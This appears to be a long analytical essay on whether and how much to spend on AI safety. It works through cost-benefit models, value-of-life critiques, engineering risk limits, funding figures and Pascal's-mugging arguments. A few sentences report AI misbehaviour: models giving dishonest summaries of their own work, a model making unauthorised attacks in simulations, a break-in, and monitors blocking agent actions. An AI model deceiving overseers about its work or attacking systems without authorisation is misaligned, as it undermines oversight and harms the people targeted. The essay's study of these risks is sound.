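The 33.1% depends on the limits Jones set for each range, because he treated every value within them as equally likely, so it doesn't mean there is a one-in-three chance that safety spending is worthless. When he raised the upper limit on the risk from 2% to 10%, only 12.8% of runs gave zero, and the mean rose to 20.7% of GDP.

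*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like this assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. That is a fair description, but a reader who doubts the assumption can use a lower δ. The question is then how low δ must be before spending on safety stops paying.

### Where the best budget falls to zero

Spending a small share *s* of GDP for *T* years costs *sT* years of GDP and removes about ξ × *s* × *T* of the removable risk. To value that reduction, Jones takes a typical American aged 40. In ten years this person will have about 30 years left instead of 40, so Jones reduces the $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting, that is roughly 120 years of consumption. The removable risk is 0.5%, and 0.5% of 120 years is 0.6 of a year, so people would be willing to pay 60% of one year's GDP to remove all of the removable risk.

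The benefit of spending *s* is therefore about ξ × *s* × *T* × willingness to pay. Jones compares it with a cost of *s*. The *s* cancels, so the best budget is zero when

**ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1**

With the baseline values, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. Willingness to pay is proportional to the risk, so the left side drops to 1 when the risk is a third of the baseline, or about 0.33% over the decade. This approximation slightly understates the effect of the first dollars. The exact version replaces ξ with −ln(1 − ξ), which is 0.69 instead of 0.5, and lowers the threshold to about 0.24%. The best budget rises fast just above that threshold, reaching 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 0.5%.

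However, the comparison seems to leave out most of the cost, because it sets the benefit of *T* years of spending against *s*, the cost of only one. In the baseline result, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and reduce the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. That is about $40 million per expected life saved, four times the figure Jones started from.

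Counting all ten years of cost raises the threshold tenfold, to about 2.4%. The best budget would then be zero even at Jones's baseline risk of 1%. His headline percentages are therefore a poor basis for policy, but the method is still useful for finding which assumptions matter.

Published forecasts must be converted before they can be compared with either threshold, because they cover longer periods and different disasters. The table below spreads each forecast probability evenly over its period. The panel's experts estimated the probability that more than a tenth of humanity would die, so one person's risk depends on how many would die, which could be anywhere from a tenth of people to everyone.

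| Forecast | As published | One person's risk of death per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | 0.12% by 2100 | About 0.016% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | About 0.05% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | 1% by 2050 | 0.04–0.4% |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | 5% by 2050 | 0.2–2% |

The sceptics' and superforecasters' figures are well below 0.24%. The panel's figure for slow progress could be above or below 0.24%, and its figure for rapid progress is probably above. All four figures are below 2.4%.

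These conversions are rough. Jones's δ is the risk without any safety work, so it should be compared with a number higher than the published one. Spreading a forecast evenly over time is also doubtful, because many forecasters now expect AGI within a few years and more of the danger may come early.

### What the first billions buy

Both thresholds depend heavily on Jones's guess about how much risk the spending would remove. He assumes that spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion in the United States, would remove a quarter of it. His 0.24% threshold would fall to 0.10% if the spending removed 40% of the risk, and rise to 0.73% if it removed only 10%. Jones offers no evidence for choosing one of these assumptions over another, and such evidence is hard to imagine because no country has ever spent a year's output on a research problem.

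Suppose a government spends $1 billion a year for ten years, and this cuts a 0.1% risk of extinction by one hundredth, to 0.099%. Among 340 million Americans, that saves 3,400 lives in expectation, worth $34 billion at $10 million per life. The programme costs $10 billion, or about $3 per American per year. Discounting the benefit at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to about $17 billion, which is still more than the cost.

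So the programme pays for itself, though Jones gives 0.1% as an example of a risk too small to justify any spending. Before discounting, the programme would break even at a risk of about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,400.

The two calculations disagree because in Jones's model the same $10 billion would remove only about 0.011% of the risk, roughly a ninetieth as much as in the other calculation. His curve is almost straight at the start, so the last dollar of the first $31 trillion still achieves half as much as the first dollar. Returns fall faster in real programmes, because a government with $10 billion would hire the best available researchers and fund their most promising ideas, and by the time it had spent $1 trillion it would be paying for projects that almost nobody had thought worth doing.

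Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use engineered pandemics to illustrate another reason to expect the first money spent on safety to do the most. In their example, an engineered germ has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and such an outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories could halve the first chance, and early detection could halve the second. Whichever measure a government takes first removes half a percentage point of risk. The second removes only a quarter of a point at the same cost, because the first has already halved the risk.

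The $10 billion example also assumes that the programme removes one hundredth of the risk. At a 0.1% risk, it needs to remove only about 0.3% of that risk to break even. At the 2023 sceptics' figure of 0.016% for the decade, it would have to remove about 1.8%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown in its model, in which developers build up safety knowledge using the same computing power that makes AI more capable.

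A larger budget has to reduce the risk by more to be worth its cost. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it "straightforward to justify" spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year. At $10 million a life, ten years of that spending, or $1 trillion, would be worth its cost before discounting if it removed about 3% of a 1% risk, or 30% of a 0.1% risk. Someone could reasonably believe that the money would achieve a 3% reduction but doubt that it would achieve a 30% one.

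### A case that doesn't depend on future generations

Arguments for preventing extinction often rely on the huge number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think governments can't use this argument. If losing all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice by people alive today would be justified by a tiny reduction in the risk, and voters wouldn't accept that. Shulman and Thornley argue that the ordinary cost-benefit analysis governments already apply to roads and pollution is enough to justify spending on prevention.

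"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, estimates that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying within ten years in a global catastrophe caused by nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI. This is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The paper defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and relies mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, including a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century.

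They then propose a set of measures, including vaccine research, monitoring of waste water for new germs, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes as follows:

- If 5 billion of at most 9 billion people would die, each American's risk falls by at least five-ninths of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
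- For 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 expected lives.
- At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The measures therefore pass the cost-benefit test, even if we count only the benefits to Americans already alive, who receive about 80% of the total. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. If the reduction is that large, each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

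The estimate that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points is the weak part of the argument. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that might be ours, given what we know, and say the measures would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They admit they don't have room for a full defence. On their cautious assumptions, the measures must reduce the risk by at least 0.06 points to be worth $400 billion. If the total risk from all three sources were below 0.06 points, the measures wouldn't be worth that much even if they eliminated it.

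Most of the money is also for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley expect AI safety and governance to cost up to $10 billion over the decade, so we can't infer much about AI from the result for the whole set. On the same cautious assumptions, spending that $10 billion on AI alone would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. If the AI risk for the decade is 1%, this means removing only 0.15% of the risk, which a competent programme should manage. If the risk is the sceptics' 0.016%, it means removing about a tenth.

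Adding up separate cases like this can mislead because, as Martin and Pindyck (2017) warn in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, decisions about different catastrophes affect one another, and simple cost-benefit analysis then fails. A country that has already given up a tenth of its income to prevent pandemics will be less willing to give up another tenth to prevent an AI catastrophe. This effect hardly matters when spending is $10 billion a decade, but it matters a great deal at 15.8% of GDP a year.

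### Is $10 million the right figure?

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from ordinary choices, such as how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. The risks are small, often around 1 in 10,000 a year. If people will pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size, 10,000 of them will together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

Some critics doubt that the value of a statistical life should be applied to extinction, or even to most of its present uses. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* emphasises that it measures the value of changes in the risk of death, usually to workers, and calls many of its uses questionable. A worker who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death might not accept $10,000 for a risk ten times as large, and certainly wouldn't sell her life for $10 million. She also can't pay $10 million to save her life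 if she doesn't have the money.

This is a serious problem for Jones, whose 1% risk is a hundred times as large as the risks economists normally study. It is a much smaller problem for the $10 billion programme above, which reduces each person's risk by 1 in 100,000. An American who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk would presumably pay $29 to avoid one a tenth as large.

*The value of life in the social cost of carbon* makes a different objection, that people in rich countries will pay more for safety because they have more money, so the figure doesn't measure how much good it does to save a life. A calculation that uses $10 million for each American and far less for each Indian makes the same global catastrophe look worse to one government than to the other. Shulman and Thornley partly avoid this by counting only American lives when asking what the American government should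 pay, but this leaves out more than 95% of the people who would benefit.

*The value of a statistical life is not a good metric*, which criticises Shulman by name, makes a third complaint, that the government applies the figure only in particular circumstances and does so inconsistently. In medicine, for example, researchers in the United States often judge treatments against a much stricter limit of $50,000 for each year of healthy life gained. Shulman and Thornley repeat their calculation with $100,000 a year, roughly the $50,000 limit adjusted for inflation, and get a benefit of $412 billion, which barely covers the $400 billion cost. At $50,000 the measures as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test, though they believe many would still pass individually.

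None of this changes the threshold as much as the uncertainty about effectiveness does. Halving the value of a life only doubles the risk needed to justify a programme. The $10 million figure also counts only the lives of people alive today, so it probably understates what extinction would destroy.

A more radical objection is that nobody should do this arithmetic at all. *The End of Doom and Cost-Benefit Methodology* recounts how the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued, in the debate on climate change, that cost-benefit analysis shouldn't apply to some outcomes because they are so disastrous, however unlikely. An alternative from engineering is to set a limit on the risk and require every design to meet it.

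### Fixed limits in other fields

NASA required the companies building its new crew capsules to show that the chance of killing or permanently disabling an astronaut was no more than 1 in 270. That figure covers a 210-day mission to the International Space Station, according to SpaceNews. Yudkowsky and Soares say on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that NASA takes this limit seriously even though its astronauts are volunteers.

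The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found that NASA officials planned to use different risk limits for the same spacecraft, so a capsule could have met one limit and failed another. GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018) lists 1 in 270 in the contracts, 1 in 200 for the programme's chief safety officer and 1 in 150 for the agency's final certification. The officials also disagreed about which model of orbital debris to use and whether to count precautions such as inspecting the capsule in orbit.

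In May 2020 NASA announced that SpaceX's capsule met the 1 in 270 limit. SpaceNews reported at the time that the space shuttle's estimated risk when it retired was 1 in 90. In 2017 a NASA official had said that the earliest shuttle flights carried a risk of about 1 in 12, although the models of the time gave between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000. He added that designers could improve the calculated figure while making the spacecraft more complicated. A risk limit is useful only to the extent that people can estimate the risk accurately, and there are no models of AI risk as good as the shuttle models.

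Nuclear regulators chose much stricter limits because the people at risk live nearby and did not volunteer. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the goal that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death, according to its history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Road accidents kill about 1 in 8,000 Americans a year, and 0.1% of that is 1 in 8 million. The commission also proposed keeping the chance of a large radiation release below 1 in a million per reactor per year. Its staff have used a separate target of 1 in 10,000 for damage to the reactor core (NRC, 1997).

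The American rule for airliners, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable" and not to result from a single fault. Engineers conventionally take "extremely improbable" to mean about one in a billion per flight hour.

The limit that looks most relevant to AI has the worst evidence. During the Second World War, some physicists building the atomic bomb worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares state as fact that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided to leave if the chance was higher than 3 in a million.

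This comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, recalling a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. In Buck's account, Compton would not have proceeded if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was then "slightly less". A result just under the limit would be a suspicious coincidence.

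Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was impossible. In an interview in Horgan (2015), *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he added that Compton hadn't seen the calculations that settled the matter. Horgan himself gives the figure as one in three million, which shows how easily it changes in the retelling. Edward Teller, who had first raised the worry, later spoke of improving an assurance of "one in a million" to "one in many trillions", according to Web of Stories.

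Compton may well have said something like what Buck reported. But nobody has produced a document from that period showing that he or anyone else adopted a limit of 3 in a million. It's better to judge the number on its merits than to treat it as a precedent.

AI looks too risky by any of these standards. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, or about 1 in 260, is slightly above NASA's limit for a single mission with a volunteer crew. Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong is at least 27 times that limit.

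### A tolerable risk can still be worth reducing

A fixed limit helps decide whether an activity should go ahead. It doesn't settle whether to spend money making it safer.

In 1980 an advisory committee to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed upper limits on risk that no reactor could exceed, and lower levels to aim for. It also proposed a separate cost test, under which even a reactor that met the other rules should get any improvement that cost less than $1 million for each delayed cancer death it prevented, or $5 million for each early death. The commission's 1983 trial policy instead ended cost-benefit analysis once a reactor met all the goals. That saved argument and paperwork, but meant turning down improvements that were cheap for the lives they would save. The final policy of 1986 dropped the numerical cost test.

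For extinction, the level of risk people accept can be far higher than the level at which spending to reduce it stops being worthwhile. A risk of 1 in a million would satisfy Compton's supposed limit and most people's idea of safe, but it still means 340 expected American deaths. If $1 billion would halve that risk, the cost would be about $6 million per expected life saved, which regulators would consider reasonable. A risk being low enough to live with is therefore not, by itself, a reason to refuse the money.

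A strict limit on risk can also make people spend too much on safety. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that air travel may now be safer than is worth paying for. Looser rules on pilot training and spare fuel would make flying cheaper, so more people would fly instead of driving, and fewer might die overall.

The two tests can also conflict in the other direction. Suppose AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone and no safety work could change that. Jones's model would give a safety budget of zero, but the risk would be more than 13 times what NASA allows for its astronauts. The remaining choice would be whether to build the AI at all.

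## Does more safety work change the odds, or is it a bet on a tiny chance?

Any estimate of what safety work is worth needs a figure for how much of the risk it removes, and Jones had to guess his. Some people think the true figure is near zero, either because AI companies will solve the problem without extra help or because nobody can solve it in time. Others accept that safety work might help, but think one more researcher or donor has too small a chance of making a difference to be worth considering.

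### How much safety work is there?

The best figures are for charities. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) together gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

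Those totals are rough. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives it to another, which passes it on. Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 includes a second fund for global catastrophic risks. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million for 2026 is an estimate that covers AI's effects on young people as well as catastrophes, and by November the foundation had not published a list of the grants. Foundations also commit money that grantees spend over several years. That may partly explain why *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) put worldwide safety spending for 2024 at just over $100 million, less than Coefficient Giving alone committed that year.

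The American and British governments together spend about a twentieth as much on testing as the charities expect to give: $10 million a year for the American centre and roughly $80 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. In China, Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, but EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) found no figures for how much money reaches independent researchers.

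Companies publish little about their safety budgets. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company cautioned that this figure doesn't measure its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, as the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

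Counts of people depend even more on definitions. By one count, about 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations involved in AI safety in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar things. The count missed many academics and Chinese groups. It also included 25 people at a Cambridge institute, although someone who works there thought only about a quarter of them studied relevant questions.

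Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 373 safety staff at four AI companies, or 3.4% of their employees. She found about 200 at OpenAI, compared with 25 in the count six months earlier. OpenAI can hardly have hired that many safety researchers in six months, so most of the difference presumably comes from different definitions of a safety researcher.

In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion that year on buildings and equipment, mostly for AI. That is about $350 for every dollar the charities expect to give to safety. Even a large increase in safety funding would therefore be small next to the industry's other costs. The ratio doesn't prove that safety needs more money, since protecting something can cost far less than building it.

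The main shortage in safety work may now be people rather than money. Coefficient Giving writes that staff time is what most limits its impact, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Much more money may also be coming. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion, TNW reports. Giving away a tenth of that each year would amount to $37 billion annually, though much of it could go to other causes.

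That wealth would shrink if AI companies lost most of their value. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that several existing funders are also heavily exposed to AI. One person he consulted replied that this might not matter, because safety money would be worth less if AI had stalled.

### Will somebody solve it anyway?

In 2019 the safety researcher Rohin Shah told the research group AI Impacts that there was about a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe, even without extra effort from longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that researchers would see problems in weaker systems first and fix them, because nobody wants to build an AI with the wrong goals. He thought companies had good reason not to race, since going slightly faster would gain them a little more power but slightly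 raise the chance of killing everyone, themselves included.

Shah's 90% estimate depended on some conditions. If AI improved in a sudden leap, he put the chance of doom at 70%, though he was much less sure of that number. He would also worry more if people still disagreed about whether the risk was real when powerful AI arrived, and they disagree about it now.

His forecast included the safety work he expected ordinary machine-learning researchers to do, so it is no reason for a company to disband its safety team. A 10% chance of catastrophe is also very high. Paul Christiano, another researcher AI Impacts interviewed, estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and thought a concerted effort could halve that loss because so few people were working on it.

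The economist Robin Hanson gave AI Impacts a better argument for spending less. He thought perhaps a hundred people should monitor the problem, and that most other effort would be wasted until there was a concrete design to work on. That was a reasonable case for waiting in 2019, but researchers now have concrete systems, some of which have broken into real companies.

Part of Shah's prediction has come true. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of those accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to a language model's classification of every title and abstract. Specialist safety organisations or funders were involved in 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text was available. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers outside this specialist community.

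But some problems get far more papers than others. Over the whole period, 657 papers were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 9 were about control, the study of how to stop an untrustworthy AI from doing harm. Much safety research never appears at these conferences, so the real gap may be smaller.

Shah's biggest disagreement with more pessimistic researchers was that he expected gradual progress. He thought they probably also disagreed about whether researchers would really solve the problems or apply quick fixes that fail on stronger systems. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in looks like a mix of real solution and quick fix, since its next model passed the company's new test but was more likely than earlier models to make unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations.

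Ordinary incentives are also weaker for catastrophes than for everyday faults. A company whose chatbot insults customers loses those customers. But the shareholders of a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, while the deaths of 340 million Americans, valued at $10 million each, would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. The company's financial incentive to prevent the disaster is therefore at most 1/3,400 of what it should be, even before counting the rest of the world. Its executives also want to avoid dying themselves, but each may think that a rival will build the dangerous system anyway. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports being told by industry insiders that the race between AI companies may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

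### Luck, and where effort counts most

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has argued that humanity could avoid an AI takeover even if the specialist safety field stopped growing and produced no surprising breakthroughs, and society handled the problem badly. He called this "success without dignity" and gave it more than a 10% chance.

In his scenario, AI of roughly human ability might be easy to align. Developers could train some AIs to look for danger in others, and could attack their own systems to find flaws. If that worked, well-behaved AIs would greatly outnumber the rest, and could do safety research and patch security holes. He added that all of this could fail.

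Karnofsky considered it a good sign that the best models of the time learned mostly by predicting human text, with only a little reinforcement learning. He guessed that training would come to rely more on rewarding final results, which gives a model more chances to benefit from deception. Developers have since moved in that direction.

Karnofsky wrote that his argument was "not meant to make anyone relax". If the outcome could easily go either way, extra effort does the most good. To see why, suppose a programme halves the odds of catastrophe, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

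| Risk before | Risk after | Percentage points removed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 0.12% | 0.06% | 0.06 |

The programme removes about 17 times as much risk for someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% as for someone who puts it at 99%. So people who are nearly certain of catastrophe have almost as little reason to fund the programme as people who put the risk at 2%. The benefit is smallest for a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12%, though the programme still halves that risk.

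### Does the work achieve anything?

Some of the people most worried about AGI doubt that safety work helps. Researchers at MIRI have long expected trial and error to produce only solutions that appear to work, which would fail on an AI clever enough to get round them. Some critics argue that the field has made things worse. Ideas from the AI safety community played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now racing one another. Safety research can also speed up the race by making models more useful.

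There is some evidence of progress. The rate at which Anthropic's models gave dishonest summaries of their own work fell by more than 90% between Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's live monitoring blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions by AI agents, or over 20,000 in a month, though we can't tell from this how many would have done any harm. But in October METR still agreed that Anthropic's risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to be very dangerous.

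Both kinds of evidence are about current models, while MIRI's argument is about much stronger ones. That argument would lose support if a safety method developed on one generation of models kept working on the next few without major changes, and gain support if the methods that worked on each generation failed on the next.

Economic models can't settle whether safety work changes the odds, because they have to assume an answer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts there. That would be an enormous achievement, but the model assumes that safety research produces knowledge that makes AI less dangerous, which is what MIRI doubts.

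Doubt about whether safety work will succeed isn't enough reason to spend nothing on it. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, a $10 billion programme is worth funding if it removes 0.15% of a 1% risk. A programme with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of removing 2% of the risk would remove 0.2% on average, which is enough. But if there were also a 5% chance that it *raised* the risk by 2%, the average would fall to 0.1% and the programme would no longer be worth funding. The chance that safety work backfires can therefore be a stronger objection than the chance that it has no effect.

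### Pascal's mugging

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because any chance of infinite happiness is worth more than whatever they give up. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky described a version without infinite stakes, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magical powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a dialogue in which a mugger offers Pascal a fantastic reward in exchange for his wallet.

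Suppose you think there is a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance that the stranger is telling the truth, and he promises to save 10<sup>30</sup> lives. Paying him then saves 10 billion lives in expectation, more than the population of the Earth. If you find him less believable, he can name a bigger number. Almost everyone thinks it would be foolish to pay, but it's hard to say what is wrong with the arithmetic.

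Critics say the case for AI safety work has the same structure, with the huge number of lives at stake making up for a small chance of preventing a disaster. Defenders often reply that the chance of an AI catastrophe isn't small.

Elliott Thornley argued in April 2026 that both sides are wrong. In his example, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in return for your wallet. The stranger says this can't be a Pascal's mugging, because the chance of hell is 50%. You should still keep your wallet, since it's absurdly unlikely that he can affect the coin. A high p(doom) therefore doesn't answer the charge that safety work is a Pascal's mugging, because the charge depends on the chance that your own action makes the difference.

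Thornley thinks a better answer is that the outcome is still uncertain and his readers are at most about four steps removed from presidents and the heads of AI companies. He argues that the chance of one of his readers averting a catastrophe is therefore far higher than in the alley. That is probably right, but the chance could still be tiny, since most people can reach a president in a few steps and very few have ever changed a president's mind.

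As a rough calculation, suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety and together lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. On average, each lowers it by 1 in a million, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation if the catastrophe would kill everyone. If the chance of catastrophe is instead the 2023 sceptics' figure of 0.12%, and the same people remove a tenth of it, each lowers the risk by about 1 in 83 million, which saves about 100 lives in expectation. The next person to join would probably achieve less than the average, because others have already taken the most promising projects. These chances are small, but far larger than 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>.

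Thornley's readers raised several objections. One reader thought he was attacking a straw man, because the reader's acquaintances who declined to give to AI safety already believed their money had too little chance of helping. Thornley replied that this chance was the right thing to argue about.

Another pointed out that the answer changes when a government is deciding. It is doubtful that one person can avert a catastrophe, even if the risk is high, but a whole society could plausibly do a lot to reduce a high risk. Thornley agreed. So p(doom) is a fairly good answer to a finance minister who asks whether safety work is a bet on a tiny chance, but a poor answer to a student choosing a career.

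A third reader argued that small contributions add up. If ten thousand people each have a one-in-a-million chance of averting disaster, and all of them decline because the chance is so small, the world loses a 1% chance of averting it. This is a good reply if the contributions do add up. But if all ten thousand work on methods that fail for the same reason, they may achieve no more than one of them would.

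The most damaging objection was that the alley example also leaves out the risk of doing harm. The stranger either fixes the coin or does nothing, whereas somebody who works on AI safety might cause a catastrophe. Most people in the field apparently think that some of its respected projects increase the risk, but they disagree about which. Thornley accepted this objection too. If a project has a 3 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe and a 2 in a million chance of causing one, it's worth only a third as much as it would be if it carried no risk, and a small error in either estimate could mean that it does more harm than good.

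### One in a million

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risks, has pointed out that societies routinely act on risks of one in a million and consider this sensible rather than a case of Pascal's mugging. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and a failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airliners still have a second engine, pilots practise losing one just after take-off, and crews plan for an engine failure before every flight.

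People vote in elections with more than 10 million voters, where the chance of casting the deciding vote is usually below one in a million. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to kill everyone, although the chance of one hitting the Earth is only about one in a million to one in 10 million per century.

The aviation example is weaker than it looks. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, so a precaution that prevents one crash in a million flights prevents dozens of crashes a year, and airlines can count them. An AI catastrophe that kills everyone could happen only once, so asteroids are the closer comparison.

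One reader suggested another difference between asteroids and AI. Astronomers base their tiny probabilities on long observation and a good model, while guesses about the chance of averting an AI catastrophe could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. On this view, a tiny probability is suspicious only when it has little evidence behind it. Lewis replied that it's better to handle weak evidence by lowering the estimate. Someone who finds the idea of AI catastrophe outlandish can divide the usual figures by a thousand, but should then take the result seriously.

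Lewis argues that we should decide whether a small risk deserves attention by multiplying its probability by the stakes, rather than dismissing it because the probability is tiny. He doesn't claim that every one-in-a-million risk passes this test. Other things being equal, the same work is a thousand times less valuable if the risk is a thousand times smaller, and it may well lose out to something else.

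### Can we ignore very small probabilities?

Some philosophers would stop the mugger by treating any probability below a certain threshold as zero. The idea goes back to the 18th century, when the French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000. That was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men ignore. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton defended a version of the rule but set his own threshold far lower, at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. He thought other people could reasonably choose different thresholds.

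Monton starts by asking why anyone should maximise expected value. A casino that does so will almost certainly make a profit, because it takes millions of bets and the luck evens out. But you live only once, and if you spend your life making bets with a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of winning, you will almost certainly lose every one.

One objection is that the rule gives different answers depending on how we divide things up. Suppose a $10 billion programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If every dollar contributes equally, each has a 1 in 100 trillion chance of making the difference, which is 20 times Monton's threshold. Each cent has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance, which is below it. Under the rule, a donor should count the effect of a dollar but ignore the effect of each cent in it. Monton could say that we should consider the cents together, but then we need another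 rule for what to group together.

The rule also ranks some options as equal even when one is plainly worse. If two buttons do the same thing, except that one has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of killing a child, anybody would press the other. The rule ignores that chance, so it ranks the buttons equally. A defender could use the ignored probabilities to break ties, but the rule would still require someone to press the worse button if offered a penny to do so.

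Rejecting the rule also leads to problems, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown. Swapping a guaranteed prize for a 99.9% chance of one ten times as good seems an excellent trade. But after about 35,000 trades of this kind, you have a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of something unimaginably good and will almost certainly get nothing. To avoid this, you have to refuse one of the trades, although each looks as good as the one before, or deny that a series of improvements leaves you better off. Philosophers still disagree because every option, including making all the trades, is hard to accept.

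The dispute matters less for AI than it seems. Monton's threshold would not rule out a career in AI safety, since even the sceptics' figures gave it a chance of about 1 in 83 million. Buffon's threshold would rule it out, but would also rule out voting and most of what airlines do about engine failure. Government programmes would often pass even Buffon's test. Both thresholds would rule out arguments that multiply a chance of 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> by 10<sup>30</sup> future lives, but the case for safety work doesn't depend on them.

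### How much is the future worth?

Some people consider AI safety more important than almost anything else because of those future lives. The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged this view with a simple model.

Suppose each century has value *v* if humanity survives it, and the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Adding up all the centuries gives an expected value of

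**v × (1 − r) / r**

If each century has value v and carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, the expected value of the future is v × 0.8 / 0.2, or four centuries' worth. The expected future is short because humanity faces the same risk every century.

If safety work cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, the chance of surviving the century rises from 80% to 82%. Survivors can expect five centuries' worth of value, counting the one they have just survived, so the expected total rises from 4v to 4.1v, a gain of a tenth of one century's value. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* gains exactly *fv*. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value, because the risk returns to 20% in the next.

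That is far from astronomical, but it isn't small. If 8 billion people live for 80 years each, a century contains about 10 billion lifetimes, and cutting the risk by 1% is worth 100 million lifetimes. Thorstad's argument also doesn't affect the cost-benefit case that counts only people alive today.

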